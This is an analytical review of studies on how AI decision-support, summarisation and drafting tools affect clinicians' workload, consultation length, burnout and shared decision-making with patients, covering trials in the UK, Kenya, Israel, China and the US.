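Lawton and colleagues say that only 10% of consultations fell below expectations, but their own chart shows at least 14%. The reviewers used a five-point scale, on which the two lowest ratings meant "below" or "far below" expectations. The five shares in the chart are 4%, 10%, 28%, 28% and 30%, and any two of them add up to at least 14%.

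Lawton and colleagues combine the ratings for all six designs, so their results cannot show which design led to the best decisions. Even if the ratings were reported separately, only about five reviews (6%) were of consultations without AI, too few for a useful comparison. The reviewers disagreed with roughly a quarter of the outcomes, but it is unclear how many of those the AI had influenced.

### No timings or task-load scores

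Lawton and colleagues conclude from interviews with doctors that recommendation systems may increase the mental effort of a consultation instead of reducing it. They report no consultation lengths or task-load scores, although they filmed the consultations and could presumably have timed them.

Interviews are a good way to learn why something feels like work. One doctor, for example, expected to hide having read a transcript, which timing the consultations would not have revealed. But the interviews cannot establish how long the extra checking took, or whether doctors gained that time back by not having to look up statistics. Studies of AI scribes found that doctors' estimates of the time they save are unreliable, and the doctors here were mostly predicting how a tool would affect a clinic in which they had never used it.

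*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* randomly assigned difficult cases to consultations with or without AI help, while a voice program played the patient. It measured diagnostic accuracy, workflow and signs of overreliance. But the task was diagnosis, which involves much less negotiation than a decision about insulin or childbirth.

The novelty of the Shared CAIRE software could have biased the doctors' reports in either direction. They had one demonstration patient to practise on, and would probably have found the screens easier to use after a month. They might also have become less careful, spending less time checking and missing more errors. The team had written every output in advance, so a doctor could not ask the AI to explain a recommendation, as she could with a chatbot.

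The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, funded the study, which aimed to examine the burden on clinicians. This helps explain why liability is so prominent in the advice that followed, though it doesn't make the doctors' accounts less believable.

### Should the AI stop making recommendations?

Lawton and colleagues advise health services to use AI tools that provide information, and to hold back those that recommend treatments until the UK has reformed product liability law, which lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective products. They see some value in recommendation tools, but their main objection is that this law is difficult to apply to AI, so a doctor who follows a bad recommendation could become a "liability sink", absorbing responsibility that the system's makers ought to share. If she rejects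 a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the obvious question for a lawyer to ask is why she ignored it.

The advice to hospitals that still want a recommendation system is to look for a contract in which the supplier agrees to cover or share the losses if its recommendation harms a patient, and to tell doctors explicitly that nobody expects them to defer to the AI. The team wrote to regulators and the government minister about its proposals, according to the University of York's *Perceived 'burden' of AI greatest threat to uptake in healthcare, study shows* (2025). Reform is still some way off. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, published its consultation paper *Product liability* on 8 October 2026.

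Information-only tools also create work. Lawton and colleagues want suppliers to train doctors in what each tool is for, which patients its data came from and how it calculates its risk scores, and they want hospitals to set aside time for this. A hospital with a dozen such tools would have to release its doctors from clinics for a lot of training.

Some of the doctors also saw advantages in having a recommendation. One said that when they met a type of case for the first time in six months, a recommendation would be a quick way to check their plan without searching the national guidelines, the standard British drug reference and several other websites. Another said that without the tool they would probably have phoned a diabetes colleague or looked up the guidance. A third had missed points during the consultations and was glad to have the AI.

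An information-only tool would give these doctors less of what they valued. Figures are most useful to a doctor who knows the options but has forgotten the numbers. A doctor who is unsure of the options needs someone to put the evidence together. A recommendation does that, but this doctor is also the least able to tell when it is wrong. Lawton and colleagues therefore say that clinicians should use AI only within their existing expertise and otherwise ask a human colleague. That is safer, but it adds to the colleague's workload.

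Showing the evidence with the recommendation is close to what one doctor asked for, which was a recommendation that cites the guideline and the facts about the patient on which it relies. Another doctor was especially uncomfortable with the recommendation that had nothing to back it up. But several of the complaints about oversimplified or mistaken advice came from doctors who had the supporting information on the screen. That information may have helped them see that the AI was wrong, but they still had to work out what to do instead.

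The legal and practical arguments for withholding recommendations are separate. If Parliament made suppliers share liability, Lawton and colleagues would have less reason to object to these tools, and doctors might feel less pressure to follow advice they disagreed with. But a doctor surprised by a recommendation would still have to stop and look up the guidelines.

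## How does discussing an AI recommendation with the patient change the work?

In most of the mock consultations, the doctor never mentioned the AI to the patient. A doctor who does mention it has to find out what the patient wants, which the AI usually has no data on, and explain the AI's figures in plain language. She also has to describe the treatments it didn't recommend and, if she disagrees with it, explain why. Only part of this work is new, because good doctors already do most of it when they make decisions with patients.

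### Preferences, risks and alternatives

AI systems tend to rank treatments mainly by length of life, without considering what patients value, according to *AI and shared decision-making*, a systematic review by Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026). Some patients, for example, would accept a less effective treatment to preserve their appearance. The review describes proposals for "value-flexible" AI, which would take each patient's values into account before making a recommendation. Without such a system, doctors have to ask about those values themselves and work out whether they change the recommendation.

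Clinicians need to put predicted risks into terms the patient can understand. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, recommends that surgeons first check that the model applies to the patient, then give the result as a number of people over a fixed period and say how uncertain it is. For example, "a 4% infection risk" might become "about four in every 100 people who have this operation get an infection within three months".

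The clinician should describe the alternatives using the same outcomes, which may take longer than the translation. An AI that predicts the results of surgery may have no figures for physiotherapy, so she would have to find them elsewhere. The review also recommends that the medical record include the estimate, its limits, the alternatives discussed and the reason for the decision, which makes the note longer than one recording only that the patient agreed to surgery.

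### When a sound recommendation is wrong for the patient

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has severe arthritis in one knee. An AI recommends replacing the joint. It predicts that 75 in every 100 patients like her would have noticeably less pain and stiffness afterwards, and that three would have a serious complication. The surgeon looks at the X-rays and agrees that an operation offers the best chance of relief.

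Then the woman explains that she looks after her husband, who has dementia and needs help getting out of bed. She wouldn't be able to lift him for weeks after the operation, and she doesn't want him to go into a care home, even briefly. She would rather put up with the pain for now. She and the surgeon settle on physiotherapy and a painkilling injection, and arrange to meet again in six months.

The surgeon has overridden the AI, although its prediction was accurate and its recommendation was medically sound. A woman with the same knee problem and a daughter living next door might well have chosen surgery. Most of the surgeon's extra work here is listening to the patient and making another plan, which she would have done without the AI. The AI adds the work of recording that she rejected its recommendation, and perhaps of explaining the rejection to a patient who has seen the recommendation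 on the screen. The explanation is easy because the patient gave her the reason for it.

A questionnaire before the appointment could have shown the surgeon that the woman was not ready to take time off to recover. But her score would not have shown that the reason was her husband's care, which the surgeon needs to know about because somebody might be able to help with it. If the council could send a carer for six weeks, the woman might want the operation after all.

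### A proposal for sharing the conversation with software

In *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)*, As'ad, Faran and Joharji (2025) propose giving some of these tasks to the AI. They illustrate their four-phase framework with an 82-year-old stroke patient whose options are drugs or thrombectomy, a procedure that removes the clot blocking the artery.

1. **Collecting information.** The clinician assesses the patient, and the patient and family describe their goals and how much risk they would accept. The AI searches the medical record and guidelines and predicts how well the patient might recover.
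2. **Generating an explanation.** The AI gives the clinician a detailed comparison of the options and the patient a simpler one with pictures. In the example, thrombectomy raises the chance of living independently from 25% to 50%, with a 10% chance of a brain haemorrhage that causes symptoms.
3. **Discussing it.** The patient can ask the AI about recovery, for instance, and it revises its explanation. The clinician sees the old and new versions side by side and can correct them.
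4. **Deciding and recording.** The clinician and patient make the decision. The AI then drafts a record of their reasons and a plan for follow-up care.

The AI is supposed to present several options with the evidence for each, rather than a single instruction. As'ad and colleagues expect its summaries to leave more of the consultation for discussing what matters to the patient. This seems plausible when the AI searches the record and drafts the note. The third phase could instead leave less time, because each question from the patient produces another explanation for the clinician to check. In a stroke, the clinician would be checking these explanations while brain tissue was dying. As'ad and colleagues present the framework as a concept and have not tested whether it saves time.

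### How patients react when the doctor and the AI disagree

The surgeon in the knee example agreed with the AI about the medicine. Explaining her decision to the patient would be harder if she thought the AI was wrong.

Early in the Shared CAIRE project, a panel of patients reviewed six written scenarios in which a clinician used AI. The panel accepted that the clinician was responsible for the decision, but they felt anxious and unsure which to believe when the AI's recommendation differed from hers. One member, who had always had confidence in people, expected to lose confidence in everyone if a machine's recommendation contradicted the clinician's. Members also wondered what the AI was for if the clinician wasn't going to follow it. A doctor who overrides a recommendation in front of such a patient may have to defend the treatment, her competence and the hospital's decision to buy the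 software.

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, measured the effect in an online experiment with 1,606 US adults. Participants imagined having a scan to screen for lung cancer and received one of four results at random. A 7-millimetre lump meant a 1–2% risk of cancer and another scan in six months, while a 9-millimetre lump meant a 5–15% risk and a more detailed scan immediately. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, their measurements differed by only two millimetres.

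| Advice the participant received | Average agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Participants who chose the scan the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait six months | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: scan now. AI: wait six months | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: wait six months. AI: scan now | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Even without an AI, more than a third of participants wanted a different scan from the one the radiologist advised. When the AI recommended more testing than the radiologist did, the share who rejected her advice rose by about 15 percentage points. Participants also rated her lower and were less likely to recommend her to friends. On average, they did not penalize her this way when she wanted more testing than the AI, and they did not respond more favorably to her when she agreed with it.

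These averages combine participants with different attitudes to treatment. About 40% generally preferred to do everything possible about a medical problem. They were especially likely to agree with a radiologist who wanted the immediate scan against the AI's advice, and to disagree with one who wanted to wait. Participants who preferred to avoid treatment disliked the extra scan but were no more supportive of a radiologist who resisted the AI's recommendation for one. Madanay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought the AI was more accurate, or that fear of cancer may have outweighed their usual caution about treatment.

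If real patients react the same way, a doctor will have to explain the most when she overrides an AI to do less than it recommended. She could avoid the conversation by ordering the recommended test. Madanay and colleagues worry that clinicians will do this, leading to unnecessary scans and biopsies. The appointment would be shorter, but other staff would have to carry out and interpret the extra tests.

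The participants were members of the public who were asked to imagine having a lump, and most of them would not qualify for lung screening. They read a report and a transcript of a follow-up conversation, but they couldn't ask the radiologist why her measurement differed. Looking at the scan with her for a minute might have reassured many of them. Patients may also trust a family doctor they have known for years more than a radiologist they have never met.

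Agreement did help in a different experiment, which Pennsylvania State University described in *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026). Participants were more confident in the advice of "Dr. Alex", an AI-powered doctor, when an AI chatbot agreed with it. When the chatbot disagreed, the medicine seemed more uncertain and the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, and it is hard to know how much of this would apply to a human doctor.

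Doctors could avoid some of these reactions by giving patients a single recommendation and not mentioning their disagreement with the AI. Madanay and colleagues think this could be too paternalistic if both options are medically reasonable. But they also worry that presenting both makes the patient choose between trusting the clinician and trusting the AI. Separately, the law may or may not require doctors to disclose the disagreement.

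### How much oversight patients want

Patients generally want a clinician involved, but they also care how good the AI is. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash, where an AI would make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits, and repeated this six times with new pairs. The visits varied at random in features including the AI's performance, its approvals and whether a clinician was present.

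A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration made them 11.1 points more likely to do so. The largest increase, 32.5 points, was for AI that performed better than a specialist, compared with AI that performed worse than a general practitioner.

The 32.5 points cover the whole range from a poor system to an excellent one, and a hospital is unlikely to be choosing between those two. AI that matched a GP gained 19.1 of those points. Improving it from there to better than a specialist added the other 13.4, which is less than the effect of having a clinician present. The result therefore does not mean that patients would give up the clinician for a better AI.

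The experiment gives hospitals little idea of how much checking patients expect, because it described the clinician only as "present during the visit". She might have examined the rash herself, or she might just have read out the AI's diagnosis, which would be much less work.

Mentioning AI can also make patients trust the doctor less. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, a survey experiment, trust was highest when the doctor explicitly refused to use AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* calls the earlier results mixed and reports that other experiments found no difference in trust between doctors with and without AI support. A doctor can't predict from these studies whether a particular patient will need reassurance, so she may have to ask.

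*Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* (Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what patients would want to discuss. The researchers interviewed 18 people from the English West Midlands who had two or more long-term conditions. Before the interview, each participant received a description of "Janet", a fictional patient who needed an antidepressant, and a mock-up of an AI screen that compared several drugs by their likely effects on her depression and her other conditions.

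Many participants liked the screen and wanted to see it during their own appointments, but they also wanted the doctor to explain it and say where the data came from. Some didn't understand abbreviations such as eGFR, a measure of kidney function, and one asked what a "unit" of alcohol meant. Several doubted that all this would fit into a ten-minute GP appointment. They suggested longer appointments, or sending patients the information beforehand.

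Participants disagreed about how the tool would affect doctors. One woman thought it would remind a GP to consider a patient's kidneys before prescribing. A man asked whether doctors would feel pressure to conform to the algorithm, a worry that Lawton and colleagues call algorithmic deference. Others feared that the tool would ignore individual circumstances, or that its real purpose was to save the NHS money. A GP can answer a question about kidneys quickly, but may need much longer to persuade a suspicious patient that the software isn't there to cut costs.

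A good summary of the patient's record could free up some of the time needed to discuss a recommendation. One man complained that he saw a different GP each time and had to repeat his history until his ten minutes were nearly over. However, the participants were reacting to a PDF, so neither the possible time saving nor the extra explaining has been tested.

### Did better decisions take more time?

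Two randomised trials at a clinic in Austin, Texas, measured how an AI decision aid affected the length of consultations with patients who had advanced knee arthritis and were considering a knee replacement. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) covered 129 patients. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, covered 201.

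All the patients received educational material about arthritis and its treatment. Those in the AI group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. An AI trained on the records of more than 700,000 people who had undergone the operation then estimated each patient's chances of improvement and of complications. The surgeon and patient both received the resulting report and discussed it.

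The main measure was a score from 0 to 100 for the quality of the discussion, based on patients' answers about whether they had a choice, how fully they had discussed the pros and cons, and whether anyone had asked what they wanted. It did not measure whether the patient made the right choice.

| | First trial: AI aid | First trial: education only | Second trial: AI aid | Second trial: education only |
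|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality score | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Minutes with the surgeon | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The discussions were clearly better with the AI aid. Consultations were about two minutes longer, but the difference in length was not statistically significant in either trial. In the second trial, the plausible range was from about two minutes shorter to four minutes longer. An extra four minutes would be tolerable in a 24-minute appointment with a surgeon, but not in a ten-minute appointment with a GP.

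Patients in the second trial who used the AI aid were also less likely to regret their decision six to nine months later, and more of them received the treatment they had wanted (91% compared with 76%). Their knees were in much better condition, with a score of 69.5 out of 100 compared with 47.0. This gap is surprisingly large for a tool that only helps people decide, and everyone involved knew which patients had used it. The result needs repeating elsewhere before hospitals rely on it.

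In the first trial, the researchers ran a stopwatch only while the surgeon was in the room. Before she came in, the patient had already worked through the questions, with a researcher there to introduce them and help. A clinic without a research team would need a nurse or assistant to do this. The preparation may explain why the surgeons could discuss an extra report without running much over time.

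The trials also can't separate the effect of the AI's predictions from that of the questions about preferences, because the same patients received both. A short paper questionnaire might have produced some of the benefit without giving the surgeon any AI output to interpret.

AI predictions seem to achieve little if nobody makes time to discuss them. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* reports a trial that gave doctors an AI estimate, in the patient's electronic record, of the risk that a transplanted kidney would fail within a year. Over 12 months, 39% of patients in the AI group reported a conversation about what they could do if the kidney failed, compared with 40% in the group without AI. Users' feedback suggested that few of them used the tool much and that it didn't fit well into their work. It added little to their consultations, but it also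 didn't lead to more of the conversations it was meant to encourage.

### Does the AI narrow the discussion or clarify it?

Critics fear that an AI recommendation makes one option look correct before the patient has said anything. Giorgetti and colleagues call this a "computer knows best" situation, in which patients' preferences become an afterthought. They also discuss the "third wheel" effect, where the doctor has to mediate between the patient and an AI that neither of them understands, and the decision stalls. This would lengthen the appointment.

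The knee trials may be an example of narrowing. The AI predicted the results of surgery but not those of exercise or weight loss, so only surgery came with personal figures. In both trials, the share of patients who had the operation was about ten percentage points higher in the AI group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the extra operations may have been good decisions. In another trial, *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* (2024), a predictive tool did not significantly change the 211 participants' willingness to have surgery. The evidence that predictions push patients towards an operation is therefore weak, but a tool that also gave figures for the alternatives would be fairer.

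Supporters argue that AI can take over searching and summarising, giving doctors more time to talk about what patients value. Giorgetti and colleagues reviewed the literature and found both this hope and warnings that doctors without training could end up with less time for patients. There is little evidence to settle this, since the review included only six experimental studies.

The knee trials support the claim that AI can clarify a choice, at least when combined with questions about preferences. Patients who used the aid in the second trial reported less uncertainty about their decision. But consultations were no shorter in either trial, so neither supports the claim that AI frees time.

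They also tested a tool that gave predictions and asked about preferences, not one that told the surgeon what to do. In Madanay and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation beside the radiologist's, and they found the radiologist's advice harder to accept whenever the AI favoured more testing. A hospital that wants to use recommendations could do as the knee clinic did and ask patients about their preferences first, before anyone sees what the AI suggests. The woman caring for her husband could then raise the problem in the waiting room, before the surgeon had to explain not following a recommendation.

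## Do these tools save time or effort in working clinics?

Researchers have studied several AI tools in clinics and hospitals treating real patients. Tools that advise on care have mostly had little effect on the length of appointments or hospital stays. A few tools that only summarise or draft text have made the work feel easier but saved almost no time.

### Automatic advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted the largest of these trials. Its patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often no senior colleague to ask. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

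The officer typed her notes into the electronic record as usual. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the tool, analysed them and automatically gave advice on diagnosis and treatment. A green signal meant it had found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a serious one. She could copy parts of the advice into her notes, change it or ignore it. Because the AI commented on work she had already begun, the design is closer to a drug-safety alert than to the recommendation that the lorry driver's doctor sees before the driver arrives.

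*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. In the automatic version, the colours limit the extra reading, because a clinician who sees green can carry on.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more urgent care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

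The adjusted estimate favours the AI, although the raw figures do not. Failures were rare, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group, so adjusting for the clinic can easily reverse the small difference in failures. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

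Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The tool may have added a little time, since the estimated difference ranged from nothing to one minute and was statistically significant. At the top of that range, an officer who sees 30 patients a day would work half an hour longer. But Agweyu and colleagues decided to analyse visit length only after the trial, and they treat the result cautiously. Patients don't seem to have minded, as 95% of those surveyed said the length of their visit was "just right".

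A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record higher when the officer had the AI tool. Better notes in roughly the same 11 minutes would be a gain in efficiency. But officers could copy the AI's wording into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure.

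The researchers did not measure task load, so we don't know from this trial whether the officers found their work easier. The best clue is how they responded to 1,000 red alerts. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Of the three responses, following advice partly is probably the most work, because the officer has to sort the useful suggestions from the rest.

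Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied how Penda's staff used AI Consult during 2024 and gathered the views of 42 of them. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the clinical officers in that study thought the tool made them more thorough and did not harm their rapport with patients. Thoroughness usually takes time, which may be why better advice did not shorten visits.

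### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

Rambam, an Israeli hospital, has built an AI system called SHAKED for its emergency department. Hadar (2026), writing for the news site ynet, reports that the system analyses patients' data in real time and identifies cases that doctors might miss. A trial registration from the hospital, reproduced by Syfrah, describes a system that gives doctors recommendations on diagnosis and treatment, which is probably SHAKED.

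*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation of SHAKED, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, that compared two emergency units over four weeks, with 1,138 patients between them. Doctors in only one unit could use SHAKED. Yesil reports that reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but that length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but this difference was not statistically significant.

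Length of stay is a poor measure of a doctor's workload, because a patient who spends 4.9 hours in an emergency department spends most of that time waiting for blood results, a scan, a specialist or a bed. If SHAKED saved the doctor five minutes of reading per patient, each patient would probably still go home at the same time, but the doctor would save an hour over 12 patients.

Yesil reports that the share of doctors using SHAKED also fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and that each extra hour on shift reduced the odds of a doctor opening it by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At that rate, a doctor who opened SHAKED for half her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours and one in 15 after eight.

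Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. This reasonably explains the decline within a shift, although the department may also have been busier later on, or the doctor may already have known her remaining patients. Tiredness explains the decline over four weeks less well, because doctors are no further into their shifts in the last week than in the first. Some may have tried SHAKED out of curiosity and then decided it was seldom worth opening.

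The odds that a doctor would use the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors kept it for decisions where they expected it to help. If they chose these cases well, using it in 30% of cases could be more efficient than using it in 68%.

Results from other emergency tools vary. In MARS-ED, a randomised trial at Maastricht University Medical Center, doctors saw an AI risk score after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports that the score changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients and that length of stay was similar with and without it. The score could hardly have saved these doctors time, since they had done most of their thinking before seeing it.

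An AI tool did better in triage, the quick assessment, usually by a nurse, that decides how soon each patient sees a doctor. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Better triage decisions can shorten many people's waits because each decision affects the whole queue, but the nurse might be doing just as much work as before.

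### How a task can take as long but feel easier

AICare, a Chinese system for kidney medicine and obstetrics, is an example of time and effort changing separately. Its screen combines information with a recommendation, showing a graph of the patient's predicted risk over successive visits, a list of the results that most influenced the prediction, and a short text with advice.

Hospitals already use AICare, but *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on anonymised past cases, in a quiet office with no patients waiting. The 16 participants included senior doctors, nurses and medical students. Each person judged the risk for ten patients, five with AICare and five with a plain electronic summary of the same kind of data. The risk was death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for obstetric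 patients.

| | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case, all clinicians (12) | 113 | 118 |
| Seconds per case, senior clinicians (9) | 114 | 132 |
| Seconds per case, junior clinicians (3) | 111 | 75 |
| Task load out of 100, all clinicians (16) | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Task load out of 100, senior clinicians (9) | 44.4 | 38.4 |
| Task load out of 100, junior clinicians (7) | 51.5 | 45.7 |

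The researchers had usable screen recordings for only 12 people, so the times cover fewer clinicians than the task-load scores. The falls in task load were statistically significant for the whole group and for the juniors, but none of the differences in time were significant.

With AICare, senior clinicians took about 18 seconds longer on each case but rated the task as less demanding. The recordings suggest that they spent much of their time checking. They inspected individual points on the risk graph more than three times as often as the juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. One chief physician went through the charts at length to compare the AI's reasoning with her own. With only nine senior clinicians, both the extra time and the lower task load could be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible. A graph shows at once whether a patient is getting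 worse, while someone reading a table has to remember a dozen blood results to work it out. Checking the graph for two minutes may therefore be less tiring than working out the trend from a table in slightly less time.

The AI may not account for all of the reduction in task load, because the plain summary had no interactive charts. Ordinary graphs of the same blood results might have reduced the load without any prediction or advice. A simpler graph than AICare's might have worked better, since several clinicians found AICare's "messy" or "overwhelming" when it showed many results together.

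Lower effort can also be a bad sign. The juniors were about a third faster with AICare. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy in a group of eight participants, and the three juniors in that group were right 60% of the time with AICare and 73% without it. The difference is two cases out of 15, far too few to show that AICare made them worse. But confidence rose significantly across all 16 participants, while accuracy in the group of eight did not improve significantly. If a tool makes people feel surer and check less, they will report a lower task load whether or not their decisions are good.

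### Reviewing summaries and drafts

Clinicians also have to check AI-written chart summaries and draft messages for errors and correct any they find, although these texts do not recommend a treatment to accept or override. Some of the clearest measurements of time and effort come from these tasks.

#### Summaries of the patient's chart

In early 2026, Chin, Zhu and colleagues ran a 90-day trial of a tool that summarises a patient's chart for the doctor, made by the electronic record software company Epic. UCLA's registration of the trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes 284 outpatient physicians, half randomly assigned to use the tool and half to work as usual.

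According to the summary in Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), task load fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale. That is equivalent to about 7 points out of 100, similar to the fall with AICare. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, which would save a doctor with 20 patients a day 24 seconds daily.

Clinicians also interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software generated. If about 142 doctors had the tool, each used an average of roughly 74 summaries in 90 days, or less than one a day. Use fell from 21.5% of summaries in the first month of the trial to 10.5% in the third.

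Doctors used the tool less than once a day, yet they reported that their whole job felt less demanding. They may have saved it for the patients whose records they dreaded most. An 80-year-old with six conditions and 15 years of notes can be the hardest part of a morning, and a summary of that one record could help more than summaries of 19 simple ones. Their questionnaire answers may also have partly reflected their hopes for the tool, because everyone knew who had it.

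Many doctors may have read the chart as they always had, without opening the summary. This seems more likely than Yesil Science's less favourable explanation, that doctors distrusted the summaries and had to check every one. Concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations were raised by 57.1% of users, but doctors who checked every summary in full would probably have taken longer than before, and they did not.

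#### Summaries of a hospital stay

A ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital in Redwood City, California, found a similar mismatch between perceived and measured time savings. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, an AI drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays every night and emailed them to the doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. More than 65% of clinicians thought the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third estimated saving over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant, according to TechTarget.

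These doctors may have been right about the benefit. The researchers suggest that the drafts helped mainly by taking over mental work, and people often judge how long a task took by how hard it was. But a hospital that planned its rotas around the most optimistic estimates would expect more than five times the measured time saving.

#### Edits to messages and reports

*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues on doctors' edits to AI-drafted replies to patients. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent, although messages about clinical interpretation, such as what a test result means, took the most time each.

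Suppose a doctor spends three minutes on each of ten messages about test results, and 45 seconds correcting the appointment details in each of 60 other messages. The test results take her 30 minutes and the corrections take 45. Giving the AI access to the clinic's calendar could remove many of the corrections, and a receptionist could deal with some of the rest. But explaining a worrying test result needs the doctor's judgement, and it would take her time even if she had no draft.

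Radiologists face a similar problem with AI-drafted reports. *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 101 studies of AI-written text in medical imaging. In one study of brain scans, AI help cut the initial reading time by 13%, from 61 to 53 seconds. But when the AI drafted the final conclusion, radiologists spent longer editing and changed more of the text, which a department that timed only the reading would have missed.

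The same review includes a large study of chest X-rays, in which radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI-written reports and 73.3% of human-written ones. The AI's reports needed correction only slightly more often, which seems promising for workload because a person had to spend time writing each of the human reports. However, none of the 101 studies in the review had a low risk of bias.

### Burnout

The evidence on burnout is more encouraging than that on time, but it comes mostly from short studies and questionnaires. Yesil Science reports that in the chart-summary trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.24 points on a four-point scale and the overall burnout score by 0.20. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after survey because the trial was randomised, so a quiet month or a new rota would have affected both groups.

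Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribe programs or to their usual way of writing notes. They measured time spent on notes from logs and burnout by questionnaire. The university's announcement, UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, also lists improved well-being as a possible benefit. The researchers want longer studies at several institutions to confirm this. The trial lasted two months, and burnout usually takes much longer to develop or go away.

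A tool can make things worse for some clinicians even when the average result improves. The researchers in the Stanford pilot concluded that the drafts might reduce burnout, but TechTarget notes that burnout scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey and that mental load rose for three. In a group this small, one bad week on the ward could explain any of these changes. Some doctors may also find it more tiring to correct a drafted summary than to write their own.

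Doctors' attitudes to AI may matter more for burnout than how often they use it. *Generative AI does not cure doctor burnout* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a survey of 961 Chinese physicians that found no direct link between how often they used generative AI and burnout. Physicians who saw the technology as risky had 80% higher odds of burnout, while those who found it useful were more likely to be fulfilled by their work. In interviews, some described "verification fatigue" from constantly checking AI-generated text, partly because nobody had settled who was legally responsible for it.

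The survey questioned everyone once, so it cannot show whether worry about AI errors or exhaustion came first. The worry could wear doctors down, but exhausted doctors may see more risk in everything, including new software. Among doctors working three or more night shifts a week, those who used generative AI had about 14 times the odds of burnout of those who didn't. This is the survey's most dramatic and least reliable figure, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 81.

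The Stanford researchers warn that any improvement might disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients, epocrates reports. An average saving of 2.9 minutes per summary would leave very little time for extra patients.

### What an average means when few doctors use the tool

These studies are hard to compare because they asked clinicians to review different things and gave them different amounts of choice about it.

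| Study | What clinicians reviewed | Choice about using it | Result for time | Result for effort or burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda Health | Advice on diagnosis and treatment | Advice appeared automatically; following it was optional | Median visit of 11 minutes with and without AI | Not measured |
| SHAKED | Recommendations for emergency patients | Optional; use fell from 68% to 30% | Stay of 4.9 hours in both units | None reported |
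| AICare | Risk predictions and advice for past cases | Researchers assigned it for half the cases | No significant change | Task load fell |
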